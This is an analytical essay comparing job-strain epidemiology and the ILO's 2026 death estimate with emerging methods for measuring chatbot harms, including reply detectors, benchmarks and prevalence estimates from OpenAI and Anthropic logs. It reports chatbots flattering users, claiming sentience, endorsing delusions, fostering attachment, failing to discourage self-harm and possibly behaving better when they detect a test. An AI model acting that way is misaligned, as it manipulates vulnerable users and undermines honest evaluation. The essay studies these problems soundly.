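For heart disease, Bonde and colleagues found a relative risk of 1.18 in 13 studies that used people's own reports and 1.06 in seven that used a job-exposure matrix, so the excess risk was two thirds smaller with the matrix. Self-reports may have inflated the risk, or the matrix may be too blunt, since it gives bus drivers the same score whether their timetable is reasonable or impossible. In the Swedish COPSOQ data, answers about influence varied mostly between colleagues in the same workplace, so any group average discards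 much of the variation, including some that reflects real differences in their work.

People also leave jobs that make them ill. If the most exhausted call handlers quit before the survey, researchers meet only those who can cope, and the job looks safer than it is. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting people when they start a job and following them after they leave. Registers are good for this because nobody has to answer a second questionnaire. In *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, Rugulies, Framke and colleagues (2020) followed 1.66 million Danish employees in this way, assigned job strain by occupation, and found a relative risk of 1.10.

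The results for people whose exposure changed are more puzzling. Compared with people who stayed free of job strain, those who stayed in it had a relative risk of 1.07 in the following year. The relative risk was 1.20 both for those who had just moved out of job strain and for those who had just moved into it. Leaving a harmful job should not be worse than staying in it. Perhaps people whose health was already failing moved to easier work, or perhaps changing occupation is itself stressful.

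Social class could also explain the association, since people with less education are more likely to have little control at work and to have heart disease. Adjusting for class lowered the depression result only slightly, from 1.27 to 1.22. In the Danish heart disease study, however, Bonde and colleagues note that the link with job strain at the start of follow-up held after adjustment for income but disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for education.

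It is hard to know how much to adjust for other factors. Education largely determines which occupations are open to someone, so adjusting for it may remove some of the effect of the job. Adjusting for smoking and high blood pressure may do the same, because they cause heart disease but may also be how a stressful job causes it. In 14 studies that reported results both ways, adjusting for such factors reduced the relative risk from 1.24 to 1.12. The unadjusted figure is too high if smokers simply tend to have worse jobs, but if bad jobs make people smoke, adjusting for smoking removes part of the job's effect and makes the estimate too low.

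Other choices hide effects. Most researchers measure the job once and assume it stayed the same for the next decade. Splitting scores at the median also groups people in moderately demanding jobs with people in much worse ones. When the Danish researchers used quartiles to pick out more extreme jobs, the relative risk rose from 1.07 to 1.24. Bonde and colleagues conclude that biases run in both directions, that their net direction is unknown, and that any true effect on heart disease is probably small.

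### Does job strain cause depression?

The dispute over depression is largely about whether to adjust for how many depressive symptoms people had at the first survey. When Madsen and colleagues did so, the association effectively vanished, with the relative risk falling from 1.27 to 1.03 (interval 0.81 to 1.32).

Sceptics can easily explain the link between job strain and depression. People with some symptoms rate their jobs badly and are also more likely to become seriously depressed, so on this view job strain is a marker of their mood and not a cause of their illness. In *Are depressive disorders caused by psychosocial stressors at work?*, Mikkelsen, Coggon and colleagues (2021) describe the problem as common method bias and misclassified diagnoses. Misclassification matters in studies that use a symptom questionnaire instead of a doctor's diagnosis. If 5% of workers become depressed,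 and the questionnaire has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, about 70% of the people it flags will not have depression. Such a study mostly measures milder unhappiness, which is more likely to affect people's answers about their jobs.

Those who think the link is causal interpret the same adjustment differently. Someone who has spent three years in a bad job may already have symptoms from it at the first survey. Adjusting for those symptoms then removes the effect the study is looking for. Researchers can't separate this explanation from the sceptics' with a single survey at the start, because both predict that people with symptoms will report more job strain and have more depression later.

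Madsen and colleagues provide some further evidence that the link is causal. Excluding the fifth of people with the most symptoms left the relative risk almost unchanged at 1.25, although the confidence interval then included 1. Among people who began without marked symptoms, job strain still predicted later symptoms after adjustment for their exact starting score, with a relative risk of 1.16. People who reported job strain in two surveys about five years apart had a higher relative risk of hospital treatment (1.56) than people who reported it once (1.23). This is what one would expect if the damage accumulates, but a persistently gloomy person would also be more likely to report job strain twice.

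*Adverse Psychosocial Work Environments and Depression*, a narrative review, describes this research and a similar Swedish review as a solid basis for judging the relationship. Madsen and colleagues think confounding is unlikely to explain all of the association, but that the association may overstate the causal effect. That seems about right, because there is reasonable evidence that bad jobs cause some depression but only weak evidence for how much. The table shows how much the size of the effect matters, using exposure rates of 15% for heart disease and 16.6% for depression.

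| Illness and evidence | Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, cohorts with published results | 1.43 | 6.1% |
| Heart disease, all 13 cohorts | 1.23 | 3.3% |
| Heart disease, job-exposure matrix | 1.06 | 0.9% |
| Depression, published studies | 1.77 | 11.3% |
| Depression, hospital records | 1.27 | 4.3% |
| Depression, hospital records, adjusted for earlier symptoms | 1.03 | 0.5% |

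A large trial could settle the question, but Madsen and colleagues think one may not be feasible because hospital-treated depression is so rare among workers. They suggest trials that reduce job strain and measure depressive symptoms instead of hospital treatment, and studies of what happens to depression when a country changes its laws on workplace stress.

### The ILO's estimate of 840,000 deaths

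In April 2026, the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO, 2026) linked five workplace hazards to 840,088 deaths a year and 44.9 million lost years of healthy life in *The psychosocial working environment*. The hazards are job strain, effort-reward imbalance, job insecurity, bullying and working 55 or more hours a week. The headline of UN News' *Long hours, stress and harassment* (2026) described these as "causing hundreds of thousands of early deaths", but the report more cautiously describes an association.

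The researchers followed the steps above on a global scale. They estimated how many workers are exposed to each hazard using international surveys, including the European Working Conditions Survey. They took attributable fractions from systematic reviews and applied them to worldwide statistics on deaths and illness in 2021.

| | Deaths | Lost years of healthy life |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and stroke | 783,695 | 20.4 million |
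| Mental disorders | 56,393 | 24.5 million |

Heart disease and stroke account for 93% of the deaths, so the estimated total depends mainly on the link that Bonde and colleagues consider unproven for job strain. When researchers used job-exposure matrices, the excess risk for job strain was a third of what the ILO assumed. If the same were true for all five hazards, the total would fall to roughly 320,000 deaths. Self-reports and job-exposure matrices give different results for heart disease, although the ILO report says the two methods give comparable results.

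But job strain may not contribute much to the total. An earlier joint estimate by the ILO and the World Health Organization attributed about 745,000 deaths from heart disease and stroke in 2016 to long working hours alone. If long hours still account for a similar number, the other four hazards add little to the death toll. Hours are much easier to measure than control or fairness, so this part of the estimate is less vulnerable to bias from gloomy answers, but it also provides less evidence about whether questionnaire scores predict death.

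The estimates of exposure are another weak point. Africa, Asia and the Pacific account for 76% of the deaths, yet the ILO acknowledges that many low- and middle-income countries rarely or never survey these hazards, especially in the informal economy, which by its estimate employs 58% of the world's workers. Results can also vary widely between surveys. The ILO's first global survey of violence and harassment at work, in 2021, found that 23% of workers had experienced it at some point. When the ILO piloted a new method in three West African countries in 2024, the figures were 43%, 58% and 65%. Rates in those countries may really be above average, but the survey questions could explain some of the difference.

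*Burden of cardiovascular diseases and depression attributable to psychosocial work exposures* gives a separate estimate for the same five hazards that can be used as a check. It covers the 28 countries that belonged to the European Union in 2015.

| | *Burden of cardiovascular diseases and depression*, EU, 2015 | ILO, Europe and Central Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Heart deaths | 6,190 (coronary heart disease) | 104,864 (heart disease and stroke) |
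| Mental health deaths | 9,685 (depression) | 7,546 (mental disorders) |
| Lost healthy years, mental health | 0.87 million (depression) | 3.4 million (mental disorders) |

The ILO's figure for heart deaths is 17 times as large as the European one. The ILO's region has more people and its figure includes stroke, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the ages of the people counted probably explain much of the rest. If the five hazards cause about 8% of coronary heart disease, the European figure of 6,190 deaths implies about 76,000 deaths from the disease in total, but roughly 600,000 people a year died of it in the EU. The European researchers therefore seem to have counted only people of working age. Including deaths after retirement is defensible because heart disease takes decades to develop, but it means applying relative risks from studies of workers to people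 who stopped work long ago.

Age can't explain the gap in mental health deaths, because the ILO's figure is lower even though it covers a larger region and a broader category. The two estimates must differ in their relative risks, their exposure figures or the deaths they count as due to mental illness. The ILO concedes that there is not yet enough evidence to establish that specific hazards cause depression. A fair reading is that bad working conditions may plausibly contribute to hundreds of thousands of deaths, but that the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 840,088.

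The breakdown by sex also calls for caution. In the Polish translation of the report, the worldwide row for heart disease and stroke lists 13.2 million lost healthy years for women and 7.2 million for men, but the regional rows add up to the reverse.

### What a similar estimate for chatbots would need

Some of the data needed for a similar estimate for chatbots already exists. Companies publish rough user numbers, and the health statistics that the ILO used would work equally well as a baseline for depression. Emotional dependence on a chatbot has no such baseline, because it is not a standard diagnosis and hospitals don't record it.

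The share of users exposed, *p*, is missing because nobody has agreed what exposure means. Hours of use would be easy to count but too crude a measure. For sycophancy, researchers might count how often a chatbot endorses a user's bad decisions, then set a threshold above which the user counts as exposed. The median would be a poor threshold because it would class some users as exposed even if every chatbot became scrupulously honest, and the share would hardly change if every chatbot became more flattering.

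Anyone estimating an attributable fraction for chatbots would also have to choose a comparison. The fraction for any chatbot use compares the present with a world without chatbots. A regulator considering a rule about flattery would need a comparison with less flattering chatbots, which could give a very different answer.

The relative risk for chatbot use will take longer to estimate. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so no study can have followed its users for much more than four years, while the depression cohorts were followed for more than a decade on average. Surveys that ask about chatbot use and loneliness in one sitting are open to common method variance, and loneliness may lead people to use chatbots. Users who feel worse may stop using the product, as sick workers leave a job, and a survey of current users would miss them.

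A version of the job-exposure matrix might help. Researchers could score each version of a chatbot for sycophancy in standard tests and give every user the score of the version they had at the time. This score would not depend on the user's mood, and a sudden update would change the exposure of millions of people who had not asked for it. Like the occupational matrix, the method would be imprecise, because the same version can behave very differently with someone who wants recipes and someone who wants reassurance. People also choose their chatbots, so the users of two products may differ before they start using them.

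The formula works for benefits as well. Suppose that 10% of people use chatbots heavily. A relative risk of 1.1 for depression would mean that heavy use caused 1.0% of cases, and a relative risk of 0.9 would mean that it prevented about the same number. A regulator therefore could not tell from a study with an interval of 0.9 to 1.3 whether chatbots were adding to depression or reducing it.

Narrowing that interval would take a very large study. Researchers would need about 6,800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.1 with 15% of people exposed. At the rate of hospital-treated depression in Madsen and colleagues' cohorts, that means following 2.4 million people for four years. A study of milder depression, which is more common, would need fewer people, but researchers would have to rely on questionnaires or doctors' notes to find cases. Rugulies and colleagues could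 follow 1.66 million people because Danish registers link each resident's occupation to their hospital treatment. No national register records which chatbot a person uses, for how long or what it tells them, and the companies that have this information generally don't have the diagnoses.

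## Measuring the chatbot's behaviour as the hazard

A chatbot company seldom knows which of its users are depressed, but it can keep a record of everything the chatbot wrote to them. It could follow the workplace principle of measuring the job rather than the worker, and count how often the chatbot claims to have feelings or begs a user to stay. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Microsoft to do this. The system scores the chatbot's replies, so it doesn't need questionnaires, which a user's low mood can distort. The user's mood can still affect the score indirectly, because a chatbot replies differently to someone in despair.

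### Eight risk factors

Four of the behaviours that the system looks for involve a chatbot presenting itself as human, and four involve its relationship with the user or other people:

- claiming consciousness, for example by saying that it wants to go on existing
- claiming human experience, such as a childhood or a break-up
- claiming a physical body
- claiming emotions, beyond pleasantries such as "happy to help"
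- reinforcing attachment, for example by asking the user to stay because it would be lonely
- presenting AI as better than human relationships or a substitute for them
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- helping the user to violate someone's privacy, for example by tracking a partner's phone

Labelled examples of these behaviours are scarce, so the researchers generated their own. For each behaviour, software turned a written definition into 20 subtypes, then produced 700 single messages and 300 short conversations designed to provoke it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash replied to most of them. Another model, usually GPT-5.4.2, judged every reply three times for each of the eight behaviours, and the majority verdict became the label. This produced 47,062 replies with about 374,000 labels, of which 2.7% were positive.

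One person then checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them. That person used the same written definitions as the model, so the check shows that the model applied them much as one reader would. It doesn't show whether a second reader would agree.

The finished detector has two stages. First, a classifier that needs little compute converts each reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning and uses them to estimate the probability of each behaviour. The researchers set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of true cases in the data they used for tuning. Only replies that reach the threshold go to a model judge, which needs much more compute, and the system flags a reply only if the judge also detects the behaviour.

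| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model judge alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Classifier, then judge | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which here means the human annotator agreed. Recall is another name for sensitivity. F1 is a combined score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. All three are averages across the eight behaviours, which obscures weaker performance on claims of emotion, where no detector had an F1 above 0.58. The main advantage of using two stages is lower cost, because the system made 73% fewer calls to the judge on the test data and 97% fewer on ordinary conversations.

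A precision of 0.86 won't necessarily carry over to ordinary use, because precision depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a detector catches 76% of true cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the replies that don't show the behaviour. If one reply in 100 shows the behaviour, 88% of the flags are correct. If only one in 1,000 does, 43% are.

### Ordinary and harmful conversations

Akpinar and colleagues then applied the detector to real conversations. It flagged 1.5% of 10,066 replies in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. It flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies in transcripts that Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) compiled in *DelusionEval* from 18 people who had experienced delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots.

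The tenfold difference is encouraging, but part of it arises because Moore and colleagues selected stretches of transcript that were full of behaviours such as claims of sentience. The chatbots also differed, since WildChat contains replies from models older than GPT-4o, which most of the 18 people used.

The 1.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the other results. The two-stage system flags a reply only if the judge agrees, so it should hardly ever flag more replies than the judge alone, which flagged 0.4%. No single behaviour exceeded 0.2% in the two-stage system, so the eight together could reach 1.5% only if nearly all of them were close to 0.2% and they almost never occurred in the same reply. The true rate in WildChat may therefore be lower than 1.5%, which would make the contrast larger.

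In the transcripts of harmed users, the flagged behaviours came in clusters. After a chatbot reinforced the user's attachment, it was 7.3 times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply. For claims of emotion, the figure was 3.6. Different flagged behaviours also tended to appear together in the same reply.

The clusters could arise without any escalation. Suppose that one conversation in ten is a romance in which the chatbot claims emotions in half of its replies, at random, and that the other nine contain no such claims. The overall rate is 5%, but the rate just after a claim is 50%, ten times as high, even though the chatbot doesn't escalate within any conversation. The clusters do suggest that exposure is uneven. At an average rate of 1.5%, most users might see almost no flagged replies while a few see several a night, so a company should report how flags are distributed across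 users as well as the average.

### Tests before release

To find these behaviours before a company releases a chatbot, researchers send the chatbot test messages and grade its replies. They have found several ways to get realistic messages.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots against a design code that the researchers wrote with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. Its rules cover flattery, claims of emotion, tactics that prolong a conversation and failing to disclose being an AI, among other things. The researchers searched WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, for casual exchanges in which ChatGPT's first reply had broken a rule. They kept 322 of the opening messages and had models rewrite others to produce 647 more. Each chatbot replies once to each message, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges the reply against the rules that the message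 tends to make chatbots break. The score is the share of these 3,147 checks that the chatbot fails. Because the researchers chose messages that provoke violations, a score of 20% doesn't mean that a fifth of ordinary replies break a rule.

Moore and colleagues instead replay their transcripts. For each user message, they give the chatbot the original conversation up to that point and have it write the next reply. The chatbot doesn't see the replies it wrote to earlier messages. GPT-5.1 grades each reply from 0 to 10 for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion, declaring romantic interest or discouraging self-harm. The score is the percentage of replies graded above a cut-off.

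*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) bases its simulations on 18 reported cases of severe harm, including suicides and a fatal police shooting. GPT-5 turned the cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. It also wrote the users' messages, which grow more disturbed in stages. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each of the chatbot's replies would make harm more likely, less likely or neither.

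The most recent results come from Huang and colleagues, who tested four models released in September 2026. The table gives the percentage of checks that each model failed according to three judges, and includes Grok-3, from early 2025, for comparison. It covers only the replies that all three judges could score.

| Chatbot | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
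| Grok-4.7 | 18.9% | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26.0% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.2% | 28.5% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 44.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Grok-3 | 70.6% | 67.9% | 62.5% |

Grok went from the worst of the 26 models tested to the best in 19 months, so companies can evidently change these behaviours quickly. More capable models don't always behave better. Grok-4.7 failed fewer checks than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which both score higher on general tests of ability. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53% of the checks on disclosing that it is an AI.

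In Moore and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours, such as claiming sentience or endorsing a user's false beliefs, in 15.6% of replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o and 70.0% for Grok 4.20. Every model did better than the chatbots in the original transcripts, at 86.2%, but that comparison means little because the researchers picked transcripts in which the chatbots had behaved badly. Even the same chatbot would probably do better on a second try. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and its rate fell from roughly 86% to 50% in the replay. Some of that fall may be because the replay lacked features of the real product, such as memory of earlier conversations.

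A chatbot with a low rate of bad behaviour can still be unsafe. The small model Qwen3.5-9B had one of the lowest rates of delusional behaviour, at 12.8%. But when users talked about harming themselves or others, it discouraged them in only 5.0% of replies, while GPT-5.4 did so in 63.2%. A chatbot that gave someone in trouble six months of harmless but useless replies would score well if only prohibited behaviours were counted.

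### Models as graders

All of these tests use one model to grade another, because paying people to read hundreds of thousands of replies would be too expensive. Huang and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, most thoroughly. On 180 replies, it agreed with human annotators 82.2% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 86.7% of the time. For flattery, the judge agreed with the annotators 70% of the time, and they agreed with one another 90% of the time. People are evidently much better than the judge at recognising excessive praise, which is a problem because flattery is central to worries about sycophancy.

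In the table above, the choice of judge changes the scores by up to 15 points but hardly changes the ranking. Judges can differ much more on a single rule. GPT-5.4 found tactics to prolong the conversation in 79.3% of the relevant replies, while Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 49.3% of the same replies. A regulator could therefore use such a test to compare chatbots if the same judge graded them all, but should not set a limit such as "no more than 20%" without specifying the judge. Compared with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 may also have been about four points too lenient on its own company's Opus models.

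Individual verdicts are less stable than averages. When the researchers reworded 18 of their messages without changing the meaning, the verdict flipped in 21.9% of comparisons. About as many flips went each way, so they would largely cancel out in an average over thousands of checks, but that wouldn't help a company investigating a single conversation.

In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) tested how well models can classify harmful chatbot behaviour. They collected screenshots that users of Replika, a companion app, had posted on Reddit, and a human annotator sorted 2,123 excerpts into eight kinds of harm, such as manipulation and verbal aggression, or no harm. Twenty models then classified the same excerpts, with accuracy ranging from 26% to 86%. Manipulation was the hardest category, and even the best model was right only 75% of the time when it labelled an excerpt as manipulation.

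The models' false-alarm rates also differed widely. Of the 465 harmless excerpts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly labelled 9% as harmful, compared with 26% for GPT-5.4 and 90% for Mistral Medium 3. Two companies with identical chatbots could therefore publish very different hazard rates by choosing different graders.

These error rates probably don't apply to ordinary conversations. Ren and colleagues kept only excerpts that at least four of six screening models had flagged as unsafe, so even the harmless ones were difficult cases. The human labels aren't fully independent of the models. The annotator at first agreed only moderately with the models' most common answer, then revised the labels while looking at the models' predictions. The revision could have corrected mistakes, but it could also have made the models look more accurate than they are.

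A grader can also consistently detect the wrong thing. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* describes a small test of this problem.

In this 2025 experiment, Claude wrote 30 conversations: ten in which the user formed a one-sided attachment to the chatbot, ten in which the chatbot was sycophantic but the user formed no such attachment, and ten with neither. Claude then judged each conversation five times at every step. When a flag required all five verdicts to agree, Claude made no mistakes. When three verdicts were enough, it also flagged six of the ten sycophantic conversations as attachment, and when one was enough, it flagged nine. If a company used the looser settings, much of what it counted as attachment might be sycophancy.

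### Differences from real use

Detectors and chatbots can both misjudge whether a conversation is role-play. Akpinar and colleagues' model judge flagged claims of a physical body in 26.7% of replies in the Replika excerpts. Most of the flagged replies contained stage directions between asterisks, the usual way to narrate a hug or a smile in these apps, so the judge may have mistaken fiction for a literal claim. Ren and colleagues found that some models made a similar error, classing a shared adventure story as physical aggression. Chatbots can make the opposite mistake. Moore and colleagues found that one Qwen model often justified harmful replies in its reasoning by treating the conversation as creative writing.

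Akpinar and colleagues excluded role-play when they generated their training data. But someone who has been "married" to a Replika for two years may conduct the whole relationship through role-play. If that relationship is displacing their other relationships, a detector that ignores role-play will miss much of the exposure among the people most likely to be dependent.

Simulated users create a different problem if they can't react to the chatbot. In Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5 wrote all of the user's messages in advance, so the user got worse however good the chatbot's replies were. When GPT-5 was the chatbot, the grader judged that 86.7% of its replies "improved" the situation, although no situation could improve. The test therefore measures how a chatbot responds to someone who is deteriorating, not whether it makes people deteriorate. The grader was also given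 the harmful outcome that each scenario was heading towards, but not the earlier conversation, so it couldn't detect a pattern that built up over several replies. The results are still relevant to diffuse harm because, across the four models, replies were less likely to help at the first signs of distress than in all but the most extreme crises.

Some researchers look for simulated users that are good at eliciting unsafe replies. *CompanionSafe* (2026) compares several models in the role of the user by how effectively they do this. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting failure rate can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users receive unsafe replies.

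Even rewritten messages may differ from real ones. Huang and colleagues showed seven people pairs of messages, one real and one rewritten, and asked them to pick the real one. They were right only 29% of the time, which the researchers took as proof that the two were indistinguishable. But people who couldn't tell them apart would have been right about half the time, so the rewritten messages seem to have differed in some way that made them look more human than the real ones.

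Researchers may also be testing a different product from the one people use. They normally reach a chatbot through an API, a software connection that bypasses the app and often its standing instructions and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT through the API and the app in 56 conversations, each 20 turns long, and found large differences in the chatbot's behaviour.

Short tests can miss problems that appear later in a conversation. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in users who expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Huang and colleagues continued some of their conversations with a simulated user. When the first reply had followed a rule, the chatbot broke that rule within three more exchanges 45.9% of the time.

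A chatbot might also behave better because it recognises a test. Moore and colleagues used software to replace names in their transcripts and protect the participants, but it sometimes inserted a full name with a professional title into a casual chat. They warn that such oddities could reveal to a chatbot that it is being tested. Publishing a test creates a similar risk, because companies can train their models on it, so Huang and colleagues kept 229 longer conversations secret. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest failure rates on those too, at 20.1% and 24.0% of checks, so their progress isn't limited to messages they could have seen.

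### Hazards that are easy to detect

Akpinar and colleagues chose behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, could be defined narrowly enough to label consistently, and showed signs in a single reply. These criteria are reasonable for a detector, but they favour conspicuous behaviour. Such a detector flags a chatbot that says "I will always back you up", but misses one that agrees every night with a user's account of a failing marriage without ever promising to, although the second may be the greater hazard.

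Omissions are also hard to see one reply at a time. A single reply doesn't have to suggest calling a friend, but a chatbot that never suggests it in three months of conversations about loneliness may be doing harm. Huang and colleagues' design code includes limits on notifications and support for users who want to spend less time with the chatbot, but their test leaves these out because they concern the whole product or long-term use. HSE's developers also left out hazards when they dropped questions that didn't fit their scales. An employer can ask staff what the questionnaire missed, as the call centre did in its discussion group, but a company that analyses only its chatbot's replies has no such check.

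### The missing link to later harm

No study has yet shown that people who receive more of these flagged replies become lonelier, more dependent or more depressed than people who receive fewer. Akpinar and colleagues concede this, and say that researchers will need to follow users over time to find out which patterns predict harm. Huang and colleagues likewise describe the behaviours they measure as precursors of harm and don't claim that a single violation hurts anyone.

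The existing evidence is indirect. Huang and colleagues cite court cases, public concern and decades of psychological research showing that flattery, agreement and self-disclosure make people like one another. A flattering chatbot could therefore plausibly win a user's affection, but that affection is not in itself a harm. If a chatbot tells a widower "I missed you", the message might comfort him enough to get him out of the house, or it might give him a reason to stay in. The detector would flag the reply in either case, so a company that eliminated such replies could not claim on that basis to have reduced loneliness.

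Comparing WildChat with the transcripts of harmed users can't show how well the flags predict harm, because the comparison starts with people who came to harm and works back to their chatbots' replies. Millions of others may have received similar replies and been fine. A cohort study like those of job strain would avoid this problem by recording the flagged replies each user receives, measuring their wellbeing separately some months later, and adjusting for their wellbeing at the start.

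## Estimating distress and dependence from conversation logs

Conversation logs also record what users write, and people sometimes tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who, before her death, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Companies can search their logs for such disclosures and estimate what percentage of users make them. These estimates count only people who write something that a classifier recognises as distress, so they are narrower than the disease prevalence figures they resemble, which health agencies publish.

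### From chats to percentages

A company first writes a taxonomy that defines each kind of distress or dependence, with examples. A model then classifies conversations using these definitions. The company adds up the results by message, conversation or user and reports a percentage.

How a company classifies and counts conversations affects its estimated rates of distress and dependence. Suppose that after a long chat about her divorce, a woman writes that she couldn't have got through the week without the chatbot. One taxonomy might treat this as dependence and another as gratitude. A model that reads the whole chat may classify it differently from one that reads only the last message. A company that classifies it as dependence could then count either one such message among perhaps 200 or one dependent user.

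OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried an early version of this method in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025). They ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations from late 2024. Five checked for broad themes such as loneliness and dependence, and 20 checked for specific signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

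*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports how often about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode triggered classifiers that detect open expressions of feeling. Most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. The two organizations warn that effects on such a small group may disappear in averages for the whole platform. This concentration does not rule out diffuse harm, because someone who had become slightly lonelier would probably not trigger any of the classifiers.

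About 400 of the users had also answered a survey, and those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This agreement between the survey answers and the classifiers is some evidence of construct validity.

Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time. Most showed a flat or falling rate of emotional conversations, while a small group showed a rising one. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in the users' lives caused the changes. People entered the group on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode, so some would probably have calmed down afterwards anyway. The trend analysis also left out anyone with fewer than 14 days of use, about half of the group, including people who had quit early.

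### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of problem.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
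| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. At that scale, 0.07% is about 630,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.35 million. The three groups can't be added together because some users show more than one sign.

The same problem looks much rarer in the messages column than in the users column. If users with heightened attachment sent an average number of messages, about a fifth of their messages would show it (0.03 ÷ 0.15). If they sent five times the average, only 4% would. The two figures for suicide can't be compared even this way, because the messages figure uses a broader definition.

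A weekly figure also does not show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure for heightened attachment would be 0.15% if the same people showed it every week, and 7.8% if different people did each week. Suicidal intent often comes and goes, so its yearly figure is probably well above the weekly one.

OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the chatbot's replies were desirable. They weren't judging whether users were ill, so these figures don't show how accurate the prevalence estimates are. Even for judgments about replies, the agreement is modest, because chance could account for much of it. Two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time.

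OpenAI says it repeatedly defines types of harm, measures them, asks outside experts to review the definitions, changes the model and measures again. It therefore revises its measurement methods along with the model, and it warns that later figures may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. If the measured share of users attached to the chatbot fell from 0.15% to 0.10%, fewer users might be attached, or the definition might have become stricter. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by running the old and new classifiers on the same week of conversations and publishing both results.

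Several other OpenAI documents report test scores that could easily be mistaken for estimates of prevalence among users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in a test of emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 97.6% after an update. The test consists of difficult cases that earlier models had handled badly, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a new voice model scored 82% on a similar test, compared with 88% for the old one.

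OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes measurements of live conversations, but it reports only whether undesired replies became more or less common, and most of the changes were uncertain. For example, if 0.03% of messages show heightened attachment and the chatbot answers 5% of those badly, a comparison of two models with a million messages each would find about 15 bad replies per model. If one model had 20, the difference could easily be chance.

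### Potential and actualized harm in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, where a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own or acts against their own values. Disempowerment differs from distress, but a chatbot that confirms someone's delusions could cause both.

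A small model first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including the user's vulnerability. The table gives the rates of severe potential. The figures for value judgements and actions come from The Decoder, a technology news site.

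| Severe rating | Example | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands many personal decisions to Claude | About 1 in 6,000 |

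"Potential" means only that a conversation could disempower the user. If Claude tells a man that his girlfriend is manipulating him, a reader of the log can't tell whether she is, or whether he believed Claude unless he says so. Sharma and colleagues call the harm "actualized" when the conversation contains evidence that it happened, for example if the man sends his girlfriend a message Claude wrote and comes back to say he regrets it.

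They found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualized action distortion in 0.018%. The severe rates in the table are the wrong denominator for these figures, because the researchers also looked for actualized harm in conversations with moderate potential. They describe about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, so roughly one in ten of these showed signs that the harm had occurred. For action distortion, the share was about one in fifty.

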